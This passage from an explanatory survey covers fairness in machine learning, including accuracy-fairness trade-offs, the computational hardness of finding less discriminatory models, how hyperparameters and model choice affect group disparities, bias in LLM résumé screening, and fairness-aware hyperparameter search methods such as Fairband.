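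Because thresholds are simple rules, they can be applied to new people. The researchers tested this by dividing the Adult data into three parts, using one to estimate the probabilities, another to set the thresholds and the last to measure the gap. Across six arrangements, selection rate and false positive rate results varied by less than a percentage point on average. True positive rates varied more because fewer people count towards them.

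Separate thresholds require the company to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat people with the same score differently based on their group. Legal scholars disagree about when this is permissible. A developer who can only choose among trained models that ignore group membership is not guaranteed to get close to the optimum.

The calculation also depends on good probability estimates. In the main experiments, the researchers computed both accuracy and disparity from the estimated probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes, which stops a model from gaining credit for memorising chance results. But if the estimates are less reliable for one group, as they may be when it has few records, a reversal that seems to lower accuracy only slightly could lower it more than expected.

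### When is a trade-off unavoidable?

Dai and colleagues start from the best possible classifier, so every reversal lowers accuracy unless p is exactly 0.5. A deployed model is usually less accurate than that classifier, and it may be possible to reduce its selection rate gap without lowering its accuracy. For example, if a German Credit model is 0.4 points less accurate than the best classifier, some other assignment of decisions has the same expected accuracy and no selection rate gap.

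Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask how good a model has to be before a trade-off becomes unavoidable. They measure its value to a company as

$$U = TPR-\lambda\,FPR$$

Both rates are calculated over all groups combined, and λ sets how heavily false positives count. A perfect classifier has a utility of 1 and one that selects nobody has a utility of 0, so the useless hospital model would score badly despite its high accuracy.

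They then consider every possible set of decisions about a fixed population whose true outcomes are known. The achievable combinations of utility and selection rate gap form a polygon when plotted. The point with the highest utility is the perfect classifier, which selects exactly the people who are truly positive, so its gap equals the difference in base rates.

Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. Starting from the perfect classifier, there are two useful ways to narrow the gap:

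- **Reject a qualified member of group 1.** This lowers utility by 1/n₊, where n₊ is the number of truly positive people, and narrows the gap by 1/n₁, where n₁ is the size of group 1. The cost per unit of gap is n₁/n₊.
- **Accept an unqualified member of group 2.** This lowers utility by λ/n₋, where n₋ is the number of truly negative people, and narrows the gap by 1/n₂. The cost per unit of gap is λn₂/n₋.

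The other possible changes lower utility and widen the gap. Since each of these costs is constant, the best strategy is to use the cheaper method until the selection rates are equal. The utility that remains is

$$U^*=1-\min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1-BR_2)$$

Laufer and colleagues prove that a model has an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility if and only if the model's utility is no higher than U*. The proof allows randomised decisions, so it doesn't require reversing the decision for a fraction of a person.

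Take two groups of 500 with base rates of 50% and 40%, and set λ to 1. There are 450 truly positive people and 550 truly negative people. Rejecting qualified members of group 1 costs 500/450, or 1.11, per unit of gap, and accepting unqualified members of group 2 costs 500/550, or 0.909. The second method is cheaper, so

$$U^*=1-0.909\times 0.10=0.909$$

To reach this point, the company accepts all 450 qualified people and 50 unqualified members of group 2, for a total of 250 people from each group. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 9.1%.

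Few real models reach the threshold. A model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a utility of 0.8, well below it. Above the threshold, some disparity must remain, but it can be smaller than the difference in base rates. At a utility of 0.95, the smallest possible disparity in this example is 4.5 points.

A higher λ doesn't change the result much. If false positives count three times as heavily, rejecting qualified members of group 1 lowers U* less than the other method does, and U* falls only to 0.889, the lowest it can go in this example however large λ becomes.

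The threshold can be high even when base rates are far apart. With λ = 1 and the group sizes and base rates of the Adult data in the table, U* is about 0.915. A model with 84.4% accuracy on those data has a utility of at most 0.79, which it reaches only if all its mistakes are false positives. This is below U*, so by the theorem every such model has an equally useful alternative with no gap.

This seems to conflict with the finding that closing the gap on the Adult data lowers accuracy by just over 2 points, mainly because the two calculations assume different knowledge. The theorem covers decisions made with knowledge of each person's true outcome, whereas Dai and colleagues use only the probabilities that the features support. The calculations also use different measures of performance. A lender can't approve exactly the people who will repay, and better training won't change that if the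 application form lacks the necessary information.

Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable models can't reach every point in the polygon, and in their retraining experiment the models moved only a little within it. They use the theorem to rebut the argument that a difference in base rates by itself makes a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates inevitable. The theorem doesn't show that a company could have found a better model.

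They also show that finding a better rule for people whose records are already available can mean little. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can achieve perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap between groups on another by approving only the good payers in the first and everyone in the second. Such a rule has memorised the applicants and doesn't help with new ones.

### How hard is the search?

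A company might accept that a fairer model exists but argue that finding it takes too much computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that this objection has some basis. In their version of the problem, people with the same features form a type, and the classifier must give everyone of that type the same decision. Selecting a type changes both the gap and the utility. The task is to choose a set of types with a smaller gap than the current model and at least as much utility.

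This is difficult because the effects have to cancel out. Suppose selecting four types would change the gap by +7, −2, −3 and −5 points. Selecting the first, second and fourth gives a total of zero. One can check all 15 combinations of four types by hand, but 50 types have more than 10¹⁵.

The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. The researchers turn each number into a type of person, placing positive numbers in group 1 and negative numbers in group 2. A fairer classifier exists for this population exactly when some of the numbers sum to zero. A fast method for finding fairer classifiers would therefore solve subset sum quickly too. But subset sum is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

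Dai and colleagues can find their solution by sorting because they allow a separate decision for each person, so every useful reversal in a group narrows the gap by the same amount. In the version with types, one decision may affect a few people or thousands, from either group or both, so starting with the changes that reduce accuracy least doesn't always give the best result.

The hardness result has limited practical importance. In the population built for the proof, the current model selects one person from group 1 and nobody from group 2. The proof shows that it is hard to determine whether another classifier can remove this gap, but a company or a court would rarely care about a difference of one person.

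If very small improvements don't count, the problem becomes manageable. A program can round each type's effect on the gap, so that many combinations share the same total, and keep only the combination with the best utility for each total. Laufer and colleagues report that an approximation of this general kind can get close to the smallest possible gap in polynomial time. They tested exact and approximate methods on 250 small simulated problems. The exact method's worst running times grew very sharply as the inputs became more detailed, while the approximations stayed fast and usually found a fairer classifier when one existed.

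The simulations had only four or five types of people, and the program used the true probabilities for each, which developers would have to estimate from a sample. Laufer and colleagues stress that their approximation result doesn't cover learning a model from such data, although other researchers have developed training methods to do this for several types of model.

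## How do hyperparameters change disparities between groups?

Developers mostly produce different models by changing settings, such as the depth of a tree or the procedure that trains a network. These changes affect disparities between groups, sometimes by several points at almost the same accuracy. Whether a change widens or narrows the gap depends on the dataset and on which gap the developer measures. Research so far doesn't support any general rule about which way to move a particular setting to narrow the gap.

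Earlier results seemed more encouraging. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Perrone and colleagues (2021) and others who varied only hyperparameters or network architecture and did about as well as specialised debiasing methods. This suggests that a fairer configuration often exists for a given dataset, but the same configuration may not be fairer on another.

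### Regularisation and tree depth

A heavily constrained model can represent only a few patterns, and training keeps the ones that prevent the most mistakes. Patterns that hold only in a small group tend to be lost first, because losing them adds few mistakes overall.

The lender has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group would repay. Suppose that in group A, income alone predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants and years in the job has no predictive value, while in group B, years in the job is 90% accurate and income has no predictive value. A decision tree with a single split can use only one of these features. Splitting on income gives 90% accuracy in group A and 50% in group B, or 82% overall. Splitting on years in the job gives only 58% overall, so training selects income. A tree with three levels can split on income, then on group, then on years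 in the job for group B, which makes it 90% accurate for both groups. Limiting the tree to one split therefore lowers overall accuracy by eight points, entirely because accuracy in group B is forty points lower.

Loosening constraints too far can also hurt a small group. A very deep tree bases some predictions on only a handful of training examples, and a small group is more likely to get predictions that mostly reflect chance. So loosening a constraint could help group B or harm it, depending on how much data the group has and how much its patterns differ from the rest of the data.

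Experiments on neural networks show both outcomes. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, trained image classifiers on seven datasets and averaged the results over five runs. They mainly measured the accuracy gap between two groups, or the AUC gap for two datasets on skin disease. They compared training without a penalty on the network's weights to training with L2 regularisation, which penalises the weights' squared size, and with L1 regularisation, which penalises their absolute size and pushes many of them to zero.

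Adding an L2 penalty narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on five datasets and widened it on two. None of these changes was larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs without the penalty, so they may be due to chance.

L1 had much larger effects on two datasets. On photographs of skin conditions, it lowered AUC from 89.7% to 82.3% and widened the gap between lighter and darker skin from 2.9 to 4.7 points. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs grouped by land or water background instead of by demographics, it lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 77.5%. The gap there narrowed from 4.0 to 1.3 points because the better-off group lost more accuracy than the worse-off group.

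Privacy-preserving training also constrains a model, by limiting how much any one example can change it and adding random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about individuals. Researchers have worried that this erases the patterns of small groups first, and some have argued that proper tuning solves the problem. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) tested this by comparing a tuned ordinary model with private models, some trained with the ordinary model's hyperparameters and others with hyperparameters tuned for private training. Tuning sometimes removed the added disparity altogether, but not consistently, and on an employment dataset it improved none of the fairness measures.

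### Optimiser, batch size and network depth

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's mistakes into updates of its weights. Researchers often pick one and keep it for every dataset. Tan and colleagues tried four, with these accuracy gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset | Groups compared | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair) | Gender | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
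| UTKFace (gender) | Race | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| FairFace (ethnicity) | Gender | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Facet (visible face) | Gender | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin cancer) | Age | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin cancer) | Skin type | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | Background | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Models trained with AdamW have the smallest gap between groups on three datasets and the largest on Facet. Comparing accuracy alone would miss the difference on Facet, where the SGD and AdamW models were 67.6% and 67.5% accurate but the AdamW model's gap was 2.5 points larger.

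Tan and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser and its learning rate first. The optimiser caused more variation in the accuracy gap than batch size or network depth on six of the seven datasets, and there are only a few optimisers to try. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open which optimiser to pick. On the two skin cancer datasets, the differences between optimisers are no larger than repeated runs with a single optimiser could produce.

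Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the gap between groups. On Facet, overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 points as the network grew from 18 to 101 layers, while the gap rose from 4.3 points to 5.6 at 34 layers and then fell to 4.9. Starting from a network already trained on other images usually raised accuracy, especially on small datasets, but didn't reliably close the gap.

Whether changing a hyperparameter makes a model fairer can depend on how fairness is measured. Batch size, for example, is the number of examples the network processes before each update. When the researchers raised it from 32 to 1,024 on Facet, the accuracy gap between men and women widened from 4.5 to 5.7 points, but the selection rate gap narrowed from 4.7 to 2.1 points. Overall accuracy fell by only half a point.

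Early stopping ends training when performance on the validation data stops improving. Ganesh and colleagues' experiments on data order suggest that the stopping point affects disparities between groups, but they give no reason to expect that stopping earlier would favour either group.

### Class weights, sampling and the threshold

Class weights make mistakes on one class count for more during training. If a missed positive counts *w* times as much as a false positive, the best prediction for someone with probability *p* of being positive is "positive" whenever

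$$w\,p > 1-p, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

For a model with reliable probabilities, changing the class weights is much the same as moving the decision threshold. Equal weights correspond to the usual threshold of 0.5, and *w* = 4 corresponds to a threshold of 0.2.

A single threshold can still affect two groups very differently. Suppose their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and group A's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold midway between the two averages selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.67. If the developer raises the threshold by two standard deviations, it selects 4.0% of group A and 1.2% of group B. The gap shrinks to 2.8 points, but the ratio drops to about 0.3. Lowering the threshold by two standard deviations from the midpoint also gives a gap of 2.8 points, but with a ratio of 0.97.

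A model can have a small gap in selection rates between groups just because it selects nearly everyone or nearly nobody. A milder case was Zhang and Chu's compressed language model, which passed a fairness test only because it selected more people.

In *FairPilot*, Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues (2023) tested class weights on data from a long-running survey of US students. They used models to predict who would earn at least a bachelor's degree, and compared results for Black, Hispanic and multiracial students with those for Asian and White students over ten divisions of the data. They report that decision trees with balanced class weights, which give the two classes equal influence, were generally fairer, but that unweighted trees were more accurate.

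Among the eight trees the paper lists as the best trade-offs, the two with balanced weights are less accurate (65.5% and 68.7%) than the other six (72.7% to 75.2%). The gain in fairness is harder to check, because the paper doesn't make clear whether a higher score on its scale means more equality or less, and two columns for different fairness measures in that list contain identical numbers.

Developers can also try to reduce disparities by rebalancing the training data, either repeating examples from small groups or leaving out examples from large ones. When Tan and colleagues did this, the accuracy gap widened on six of their seven datasets, although the selection rate gap narrowed on five. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap grew from 2.9 to 5.0 points while the selection rate gap fell from 22 to 9 points. On Facet, both gaps widened.

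### Model family and input features

Developers could also compare families of models before tuning any of them. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a low-resource first step for organisations that lack the resources for a long search within one family. Its case study uses US mortgage records from 2021 and five families: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, single decision trees, naive Bayes and random forests. The paper also compares models with and without race as a feature.

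A comparison like this can't fully separate the effect of a model family from the effect of its settings. Samad and colleagues used logistic regression without regularisation, and took the settings for random forests and nearest neighbours from an earlier study. A different tree depth or penalty might change how the families rank. Public mortgage records also lack credit scores and don't show who later defaulted.

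Random forests had the smallest average selection rate gap on all three datasets in Hays and colleagues' retraining experiment, which is the closest any result comes to a consistent effect. But on the mortgage data their gap was only slightly smaller than that of gradient-boosted trees, and the order of the other two methods varied by dataset.

Di Carlo and colleagues got a different result on the student data. Random forests were the most accurate, while support vector classifiers, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, did best on a measure of equal false positive rates. Moving from the most accurate model to the fairest lowered accuracy by 10% and improved the fairness score by 25%. On another measure, no model family was consistently best. Hays and colleagues didn't test support vector classifiers and measured a different gap, so the two experiments don't directly contradict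 each other.

The choice of input features is also a setting. Samad and colleagues point out that removing sensitive features, which is the most common instinct, often fails because other features are correlated with them. The three-level tree in the lending example has to separate the groups, but it could do so by postcode, so removing the group label would change little. If no other feature were a good substitute, removing the label would leave group B with the income rule that doesn't work for it.

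Giving the model each person's group doesn't reliably reduce disparities either. Tan and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate classifier for each group. Compared with ordinary training, it narrowed the accuracy gap on two datasets, left it unchanged on one and widened it on four. On Waterbirds the gap rose from 2.9 to 20.4 points, and overall accuracy fell by 11 points. A likely reason is that each classifier learns from only part of the data, which does the most harm to the group with the least data.

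Free text contains many more clues to a person's group than a table of features does. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested language models on anonymised résumés that differed only in the line listing the applicant's languages. It excluded jobs that asked for particular languages and ran 3,920 comparisons per model across 98 jobs. In every model, the rate at which a résumé beat the neutral version depended on the ethnic group its language suggested. The statistical test (*p* < 10⁻¹¹) leaves little doubt that the difference exists, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. An employer that deletes only names before screening would leave the language line in.

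### Language models that screen people

A company that uses a ready-made language model to screen applicants mainly decides which model to use, how to word the prompt and whether the model may decline to choose. It doesn't set a tree depth or a learning rate.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models using the same prompt and 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model decided whether to approve each profile for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved profiles with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, while Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, favored Black names by 3.0 points. Four models showed no clear difference.

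The researchers see a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human preferences caused it. They didn't test that cause, and the evidence for a general trend is weak because the older generation consists of one model. The experiment does show that one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's, even from the same developer. The larger Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a gap of only 0.2 points. A model can also have a gender gap without a clear racial one, as Claude 3 Haiku did. It answered yes for women 5.8 points more often than for men, the largest gender gap of all the models.

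None of this shows whether equally accurate models differ, because these pairs have no right answer to score. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy as well in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They used language models to write résumés for real job descriptions, then added or removed qualifications so that one candidate was clearly better. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the screener picked the better candidate. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates, for which the right response is to decline to choose.

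Some of the nine models tested have almost the same accuracy. The last three columns of this table show each model's results for an equally qualified man and woman.

| Job | Model | Accuracy | Chose the man | Chose the woman | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | GPT-5 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Software engineer | Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Nurse practitioner | GPT-5 | 90% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
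| Nurse practitioner | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 17% | 31% | 53% |

An employer who chose a model for hiring software engineers by accuracy alone would have picked Gemma over GPT-5, and so introduced a 15-point preference for women among equally qualified candidates. For hiring nurses, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, but only one treats men and women equally. These results come from artificial résumés, and Castleman and colleagues found lower accuracy on real ones, so the exact figures may not hold in real hiring.

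Allowing a model to decline to choose can also change which group it favours. For software engineering jobs, the models favoured Black applicants over equally qualified White ones when they had to choose, and White applicants when they could decline.

Models that answer questions about images differ in a similar way. Tan and colleagues asked several of them, without further training, questions such as whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. Over five datasets, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemma 3 27B had similar average accuracies, 76.0% and 75.8%, but their average accuracy gaps between groups were 11.1 and 3.2 points. The researchers conclude that the choice of model family matters more than size, but the gap also varied widely within the Gemma family, from 10.5 points in the version with 4 billion parameters to 2.1 points in the one with 12 billion.

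Evidence on prompt wording is weaker. Castleman and colleagues describe the results from three versions of their prompt as similar, which is true on average but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 was 97% accurate with both the original prompt and one that a language model had reworded. But with the reworded prompt, it declined to choose between equal candidates in 72% of cases instead of 95%, so it picked a winner without good grounds more than five times as often. The researchers don't break these choices down by group, so it is unclear whether the extra picks favoured any group.

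The evidence does not extend to fine-tuning settings. The closest experiment, by Ginjala and colleagues, compares audio compression levels in fine-tuned speech recognition models. It concerns transcription errors, so a company that fine-tunes a language model to judge applicants would have to run its own comparison.

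## How can a hyperparameter search take fairness into account?

No setting narrows the gap between groups on every dataset, so a developer who wants a fairer model has to try many configurations and measure each one. Most developers already run a search like this to improve accuracy. Measuring fairness as well takes almost no extra computation, because it uses the same predictions on the validation data. Deciding how the search should use both scores is harder, because most search methods can improve only one.

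### Ordinary search

**Random search** draws a value for each hyperparameter at random, trains the model and repeats until the budget runs out. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new values, but it makes no assumptions about the problem and usually does better than trying every point on a regular grid.

**Bayesian optimisation** uses the results so far to choose what to try next. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the error of each untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to try the configuration with the highest expected improvement. If *f*(*x*) is the error of configuration *x* and *f*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest error found so far, then

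$$EI(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ f_{best}-f(x)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. A configuration certain to have an error of 9.8% has an expected improvement of 0.2 points. Another is equally likely to have an error of 8% or 14%. Half the time it improves on the best by 2 points, and the other half the developer ignores it, so its expected improvement is 1 point and the search tries it despite the risk.

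Gaussian processes become slow as results accumulate, and they work poorly with choices that aren't numbers, such as the type of model. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) handles such choices better. It compares the hyperparameter values that are common among good results with those common among the rest.

**Successive halving** saves computation by dropping weak configurations early. It trains many configurations on a small part of the data, removes the worse half, doubles the data for the rest and repeats until one is left. This can eliminate the best configuration, because those that do best on a little data don't always do best on more. Starting with fewer configurations and more data makes the early rankings more reliable, but leaves more configurations untried.

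**Hyperband** avoids settling this in advance by running successive halving several times, each with a different starting point. Each run is called a bracket. The table shows how many configurations each bracket trains at each stage, using the settings from *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), which keep a third of the configurations at each stage instead of half.

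| Share of training data | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 | Bracket 3 | Bracket 4 | Bracket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 81 | | | | |
| 3.7% | 27 | 34 | | | |
| 11% | 9 | 11 | 15 | | |
| 33% | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In total, Hyperband tries 143 configurations in 206 training runs. With the same budget, random search could train only 24 configurations on the full data.

### Adding the two scores together

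The simplest way to include fairness is to combine it with performance in a weighted sum:

$$g=\alpha\cdot\text{performance}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fairness}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The weight α is the relative importance of performance, so α = 1 gives an ordinary search. Any search method that can maximise one number can maximise *g*.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises, however. Suppose the lender has three candidates and measures fairness as 1 minus the selection rate gap.

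| Model | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40 points | 0.60 |
| Y | 88% | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Z | 86% | 10 points | 0.90 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, since none beats another on both objectives. But Z has the highest *g* when α is below about 0.88 and X does when α is above that, so no value of α selects Y, even though a lender that needs at least 87% accuracy would want it. On a plot of accuracy against fairness, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z. A frontier with a dent like this is called non-convex, and a weighted sum can't select the models inside the dent.

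The result also depends on the scale of each score. Here accuracy varies by 4 points and fairness by 30, so with equal weights the choice depends almost entirely on fairness. If the lender switched to a fairness measure with a narrower range, the same α could lead to a different model.

### Setting a limit on disparity

A developer can instead choose the best-performing configuration among those whose disparity stays below a limit. With a limit of 35 points on the selection rate gap, the lender would choose Y.

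Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, built this into Bayesian optimisation. Their method fits one Gaussian process to the error and another to the disparity *c*(*x*). It then multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the configuration meets the limit ε:

$$cEI(x)=EI(x)\cdot P\left(c(x)\le\varepsilon\right)$$

A configuration with an expected improvement of 2 points but only a 10% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.2. Another with an expected improvement of 0.5 points and an 80% chance scores 0.4, so the search tries that one first. Improvement is measured against the best configuration found so far that meets the limit. Until the search has found one, it ignores accuracy and tries the configuration most likely to meet the limit.

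Perrone and colleagues give an example with random forests that predict reoffending. Choosing a configuration with 67% accuracy instead of one with 69% reduced the unfairness score from 0.13 to 0.04. The method works with any type of model and any measure of disparity, and it can enforce several limits at once.

It works less well when nobody knows what the limit should be. If the lender set the limit at 29 points instead of 35, the search would reject Y for missing it by one point and return the less accurate Z. If no configuration can meet the limit, the search uses its whole budget looking for one. And because the search focuses on one trade-off, the developer learns little about the alternatives. Weerts and colleagues point out that if the limit changes later, the developer may have to run the search again.

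A configuration can also meet a limit on the validation data by luck. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses statistical tests to keep one measure of risk below a limit while minimising another.

### Mapping the whole frontier

A developer who doesn't want to fix a weight or a limit in advance can search for the whole Pareto frontier and choose a model from it afterwards. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that the frontier includes models that are only partly fair, which methods with a fixed constraint leave out.

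ParEGO, an early method of this type, still combines the scores into one number but keeps changing the weights. It also uses a formula that can reach dents in the frontier. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the quantities to minimise, such as the error rate and the gap, the score of a configuration is

$$V=\max\left(w_1y_1,\ w_2y_2\right)+\rho\left(w_1y_1+w_2y_2\right)$$

where ρ is a small constant. The first term depends only on the worse of the two weighted results, so a configuration can't make up for a very large gap with a very low error. With weights of 0.7 on the error and 0.3 on the gap, and ρ = 0.05, the scores are about 0.130 for X, 0.099 for Y and 0.104 for Z. Lower is better, so Y wins.

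Each set of weights still pushes the search in only one direction, and a poor selection of weights can miss part of the frontier. *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving* (Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the weights with non-dominated sorting. The method groups all the configurations that no other beats on every objective into a first front, then finds the next front among the rest, and so on. Within a front, it prefers configurations whose results are far from the others, to cover the frontier evenly. The best-ranked configurations go on to the next stage of successive halving. Each processor takes a new job as soon as it finishes the last one, so slow training runs don't delay the rest.

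Schmucker and colleagues tested this on fairness, neural network design and language model training. Methods that ranked configurations by their position relative to the whole frontier consistently found good frontiers faster than methods that combined the scores, which in some cases did no better than random search.

Other methods measure the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of all results that at least one configuration found so far matches or beats. They next try the configuration predicted to enlarge this area the most.

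Searching for the whole frontier takes more computation than searching for one model that meets a known limit, because much of the computation goes into configurations that the developer would never use. The search also gets harder with more objectives. With accuracy and five fairness measures, for example, almost no candidate may beat another on all six, which leaves little basis for ranking them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that evolutionary algorithms, which produce new candidates by mixing and altering earlier ones, can explore non-convex frontiers but scale poorly to large neural networks. Most deep learning work on fairness still uses weighted sums.

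### How Fairband works

Cruz and colleagues' Fairband is Hyperband with a weighted sum. Its automatic version, FB-auto, also chooses the weight:

1. Draw a set of configurations at random, 81 in the first bracket. Each includes a type of model, its hyperparameters and, where needed, a way of sampling the training data.
2. Train each configuration on the small share of data for that stage.
3. Measure its performance and fairness on the validation data.
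4. Reset α from the average scores of the models just trained.
5. Calculate *g* for each model, keep the best third, triple the data and return to step 2.
6. When the bracket is finished, start the next one.
7. At the end, recalculate α from the average scores of all the configurations and use it to select the final model.

The rule in step 4 is

$$\alpha = 0.5\cdot(\text{mean fairness}-\text{mean performance})+0.5$$

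If the average model scores 0.30 for fairness and 0.60 for performance, α is 0.35 and fairness gets most of the weight. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, α is 0.80. The two constants of 0.5 keep α between 0 and 1, because the difference between the averages is always between −1 and 1. Models trained on 1% of the data tend to perform badly, so early stages give performance more weight. Fairness gets more weight as performance improves.

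The rule saves the developer from choosing a weight, but it has no ethical or commercial basis. It compares the averages of two different quantities, such as the share of fraud detected and a ratio of error rates, and treats the lower number as the one that needs attention. It also doesn't suit Bayesian optimisation or TPE, which need the target to stay the same throughout the search.

### The bank account fraud study

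Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tested these methods in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, using more than 500,000 online bank account applications made over six months. About one in a hundred was fraudulent. A false positive here is an honest applicant whom the bank refuses.

The researchers measured performance by recall, the share of fraud that the model catches (its true positive rate), and aimed to keep the overall false positive rate below 5%. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest. The search covered five types of model and three ways of reducing the number of honest applications in the training data. They ran each search method 15 times with the same budget and trained more than 10,000 models in total. The table gives average results on test data, with both scores out of 100. All the fairness-aware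 methods except FB-auto used α = 0.5.

| Search method | Fraud recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1 | 45.0 |
| TPE | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| Hyperband | 68.4 | 35.2 |
| Fairness-aware random search | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Fairness-aware TPE | 59.2 | 80.0 |
| Fairband, fixed α | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| FB-auto | 64.0 | 74.2 |

With Hyperband's models, honest applicants in the age group with the lowest false positive rate were refused about a third as often as those in the group with the highest. With FB-auto's models, they were refused about three-quarters as often. In relative terms, fairness rose by 111% and recall fell by 6%.

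Whether this is a good exchange depends on α. The Hyperband result has the higher weighted sum only if

$$68.4\alpha+35.2(1-\alpha)>64.0\alpha+74.2(1-\alpha)$$

which simplifies to 4.4α > 39.0(1 − α), or α > 0.90. A bank would have to value one point of recall more than about nine points of the fairness ratio to prefer it. That could be a reasonable position for a bank that loses a lot of money on each fraud, but a developer who looks only at recall adopts it without knowing.

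Cruz and colleagues calculate that FB-auto's models would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants than Hyperband's would. But the study's figures imply about 830 fraudulent applications a month, so a 4.4-point drop in recall would let through roughly 37 more of them. Younger applicants probably lose out too. If both models use the full 5% allowance for false positives, they refuse about the same number of honest applicants overall, so fewer refusals of older people mean more refusals of younger people.

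Much of the improvement came from how the final model was chosen. Ordinary and fairness-aware random search draw configurations the same way and differ only in which model they keep. Keeping the model with the highest weighted sum instead of the highest recall raised fairness from 45.0 to 68.6 and lowered recall from 68.1 to 62.6. FB-auto scored higher than fairness-aware random search on both measures.

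Fairband with a fixed α did surprisingly badly. Its weighted sum at α = 0.5 averaged 67.0, compared with 69.1 for FB-auto, even though it was optimizing for α = 0.5. This is probably because it gave fairness too much weight in the early stages and kept configurations that looked fair on 1% of the data but never became good at detecting fraud.

Four of the five authors worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they had a commercial interest in a method that fits easily into existing systems. The fraud data are private, but the researchers also ran tests on three public datasets, measuring performance by precision. The last column gives the value of α above which Hyperband's result is better.

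| Dataset | Task | Hyperband: performance, fairness | FB-auto: performance, fairness | Break-even α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose | Find school projects at risk of missing their funding | 53.6, 35.0 | 50.7, 86.5 | 0.95 |
| Adult | Find people on low incomes | 99.0, 54.1 | 91.6, 90.9 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending | 73.6, 51.2 | 70.1, 90.0 | 0.92 |

The same pattern appears on all three datasets, so it isn't specific to the fraud data. Cruz and colleagues also defend using a weighted sum by noting that the frontiers they plotted were mostly convex. This is reassuring for these datasets, but a developer can't know the shape of the frontier on a new dataset before searching.

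### Including bias-reduction methods in the search

A search can also include specialised bias-reduction methods among its options. Cruz and colleagues added the exponentiated gradient method, which retrains a classifier repeatedly, changing the weight given to each mistake until the results nearly satisfy a fairness constraint. It then makes each decision with a classifier picked at random from those it has trained, so the same applicant might get different decisions on different occasions.

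On the fraud data, this method produced one model on the frontier. The others all used LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, as did every model that FB-auto selected in 15 runs. On the Adult data, the method reached combinations of fairness and performance that no other model reached, but FB-auto chose ordinary neural networks and decision trees more often.

The researchers conclude that using only bias-reduction methods can lead to worse trade-offs. Their test is slightly unfair because they applied the bias-reduction method only to decision trees. On the fraud data, a single tree is weaker than LightGBM, which put the method at a disadvantage. The result supports including such methods in a search but gives little evidence of how they would perform with a stronger classifier.

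Bias-reduction methods have their own hyperparameters. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on privacy-protecting synthetic data, tested 25 combinations of settings for each of several methods and found that the trade-off between performance and fairness changed only slightly. But the experiment kept the fairness constraints and the permitted violations fixed, and these settings probably affect disparity most directly.

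### Automated machine learning in 2026

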